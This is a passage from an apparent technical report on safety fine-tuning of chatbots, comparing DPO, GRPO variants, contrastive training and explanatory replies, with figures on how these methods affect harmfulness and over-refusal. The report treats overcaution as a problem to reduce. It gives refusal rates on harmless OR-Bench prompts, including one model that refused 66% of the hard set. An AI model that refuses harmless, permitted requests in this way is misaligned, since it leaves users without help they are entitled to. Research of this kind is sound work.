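Another option is to weaken the update for a rejected reply once its probability is very low, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* does, and leave other updates unchanged. In the cat example, cutting the step to a tenth would leave "How old was she?" at 14.3% instead of 8.7%, but it would also leave the insult at 0.85% instead of 0.2%. That trade-off is worthwhile when the rejected reply is only mediocre. When the reply is cruel, a chatbot with many users may need the full update, and the developer then has to protect the good replies in some other way.

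In their search experiment, Deng and colleagues target the damage more directly. They add a penalty only when the probability of one of the model's responses falls, and apply it only to the tokens that caused the fall. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved average results by 45% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 37% for one with 7 billion. Ordinary GRPO tends to collapse on this task, which makes the gains look more impressive. In safety training, the penalty would have to cover only acceptable replies, because otherwise it would also keep unsocial replies from becoming less likely.

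### Negatives from the model itself

Sampling the negatives from the chatbot should reduce squeezing, because the chatbot is less likely to assign its own replies a probability near zero. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO tends to work better on a model's own answers than on answers from elsewhere. It is also a reason for caution about using a separate generator of unsocial replies. If the chatbot would almost never produce the generator's replies, training on them with a loss like DPO's would make the chatbot little safer and would squeeze the good replies. Das and Srihari's loss avoids the direct form of this problem because it compares vectors rather than probabilities.

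Training on a model's own samples can still suppress acceptable replies, however. The pairs that made Llama refuse less came from Llama itself, and GRPO has the same problem even though it always trains on the model's own answers. Sampling keeps the negatives from being too improbable, but it also produces pairs of near-identical replies, which cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this in GRPO with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

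Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected replies are no longer improbable when DPO starts pushing them down. With ChatGPT as judge, this version won 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 47% and 60%. The method suits datasets in which the rejected replies are decent. If they are unsocial, it would first teach the chatbot to be rude and then rely on DPO to undo that completely.

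Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, also build preference pairs from the model's own samples, but choose the preferred reply more carefully. One model scores each sample's helpfulness, *r*, and another scores its harmfulness, *c*, which is negative for safe replies. Among the safe samples, they prefer the one with the lowest product *rc*. A helpful and safe reply with *r* = 2 and *c* = −3 gets −6, a curt refusal with *r* = 0.1 and *c* = −5 gets −0.5, and an unhelpful one with *r* = −1 and *c* = −5 gets +5, so the rule doesn't reward a reply just for being extremely safe. When no sample is safe, they skip the prompt.

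### Answering lookalikes, and explaining instead of refusing

A developer can also add harmless lookalikes to the training data with helpful replies that count as positives. FalseReject, a 2025 dataset, serves this purpose. Lu and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which adds a contrastive stage before refusal training and works on prompts instead of replies. This stage pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes apart, so that later training on refusals affects the lookalikes less. The table shows the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that each model answered.

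| Model | Refusal training alone | With answered lookalikes | With the contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Safety on harmful prompts stayed within two points for the larger models and rose from 72% to 81% for the smallest. But a judge model slightly preferred the larger models' answers without the contrastive stage, which also lowered Llama's score on one test of general knowledge from 45% to 39%.

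The comparison is somewhat biased against training on answered lookalikes, because there were only 250 of them, about 1% of the training examples, while the contrastive stage used 500 extra harmful prompts. Still, it shows that a contrastive loss, which can cause overcaution, can also reduce it if its negatives are pairs of prompts that the model should tell apart. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to separate a serious "I'm going to kill my brother" from the same words said in annoyance about a borrowed bicycle.

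The wording of the safe reply may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for normal prompts appeared in about 1% of responses. They replaced stock refusals with responses that explain what is harmful about the particular request and redirect the user. On four matched prompts, stock refusals produced gradients eight times as large as these replacements did, so the replacements required a smaller change to the model.

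This could plausibly reduce over-refusal as well. "I can't help with that" fits any prompt, so a model can easily extend it to harmless ones, whereas an explanation of why it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog doesn't fit a question about Python.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to make safety training last. With Mistral-7B, 10.5% of responses to harmful prompts were harmful after training on natural responses, compared with 23.9% after training on what were apparently fixed refusals. Further fine-tuning on ordinary data raised these figures to 70.1% and 86.5%. The model trained on natural responses still did better, but most of its responses to harmful prompts were now harmful.

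Merzouk and colleagues train a model without using refusals or harmful prompts. They use 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". While an algorithm disturbs the model's internal states to make it agree, the model learns to reply, "I do not agree with this statement". Training only on statements of bad traits worked better than including good ones such as "I love to help others". Among versions that complied with no more than 5% of harmful requests, the one trained only on bad traits scored about 19% higher than every other version on a short test of general knowledge.

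This is encouraging for the idea of teaching a model what not to be, but it isn't evidence that lowering the probability of bad replies is harmless. The loss raises the probability of a sentence that rejects insults and never lowers the probability of an insult, so in this report's terms the model trains on positives. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with bad traits restricts the model in fewer ways than agreeing with good ones, but stress that they have not tested this.

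The negative-only model also refused 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, 13 percentage points more than before training. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.
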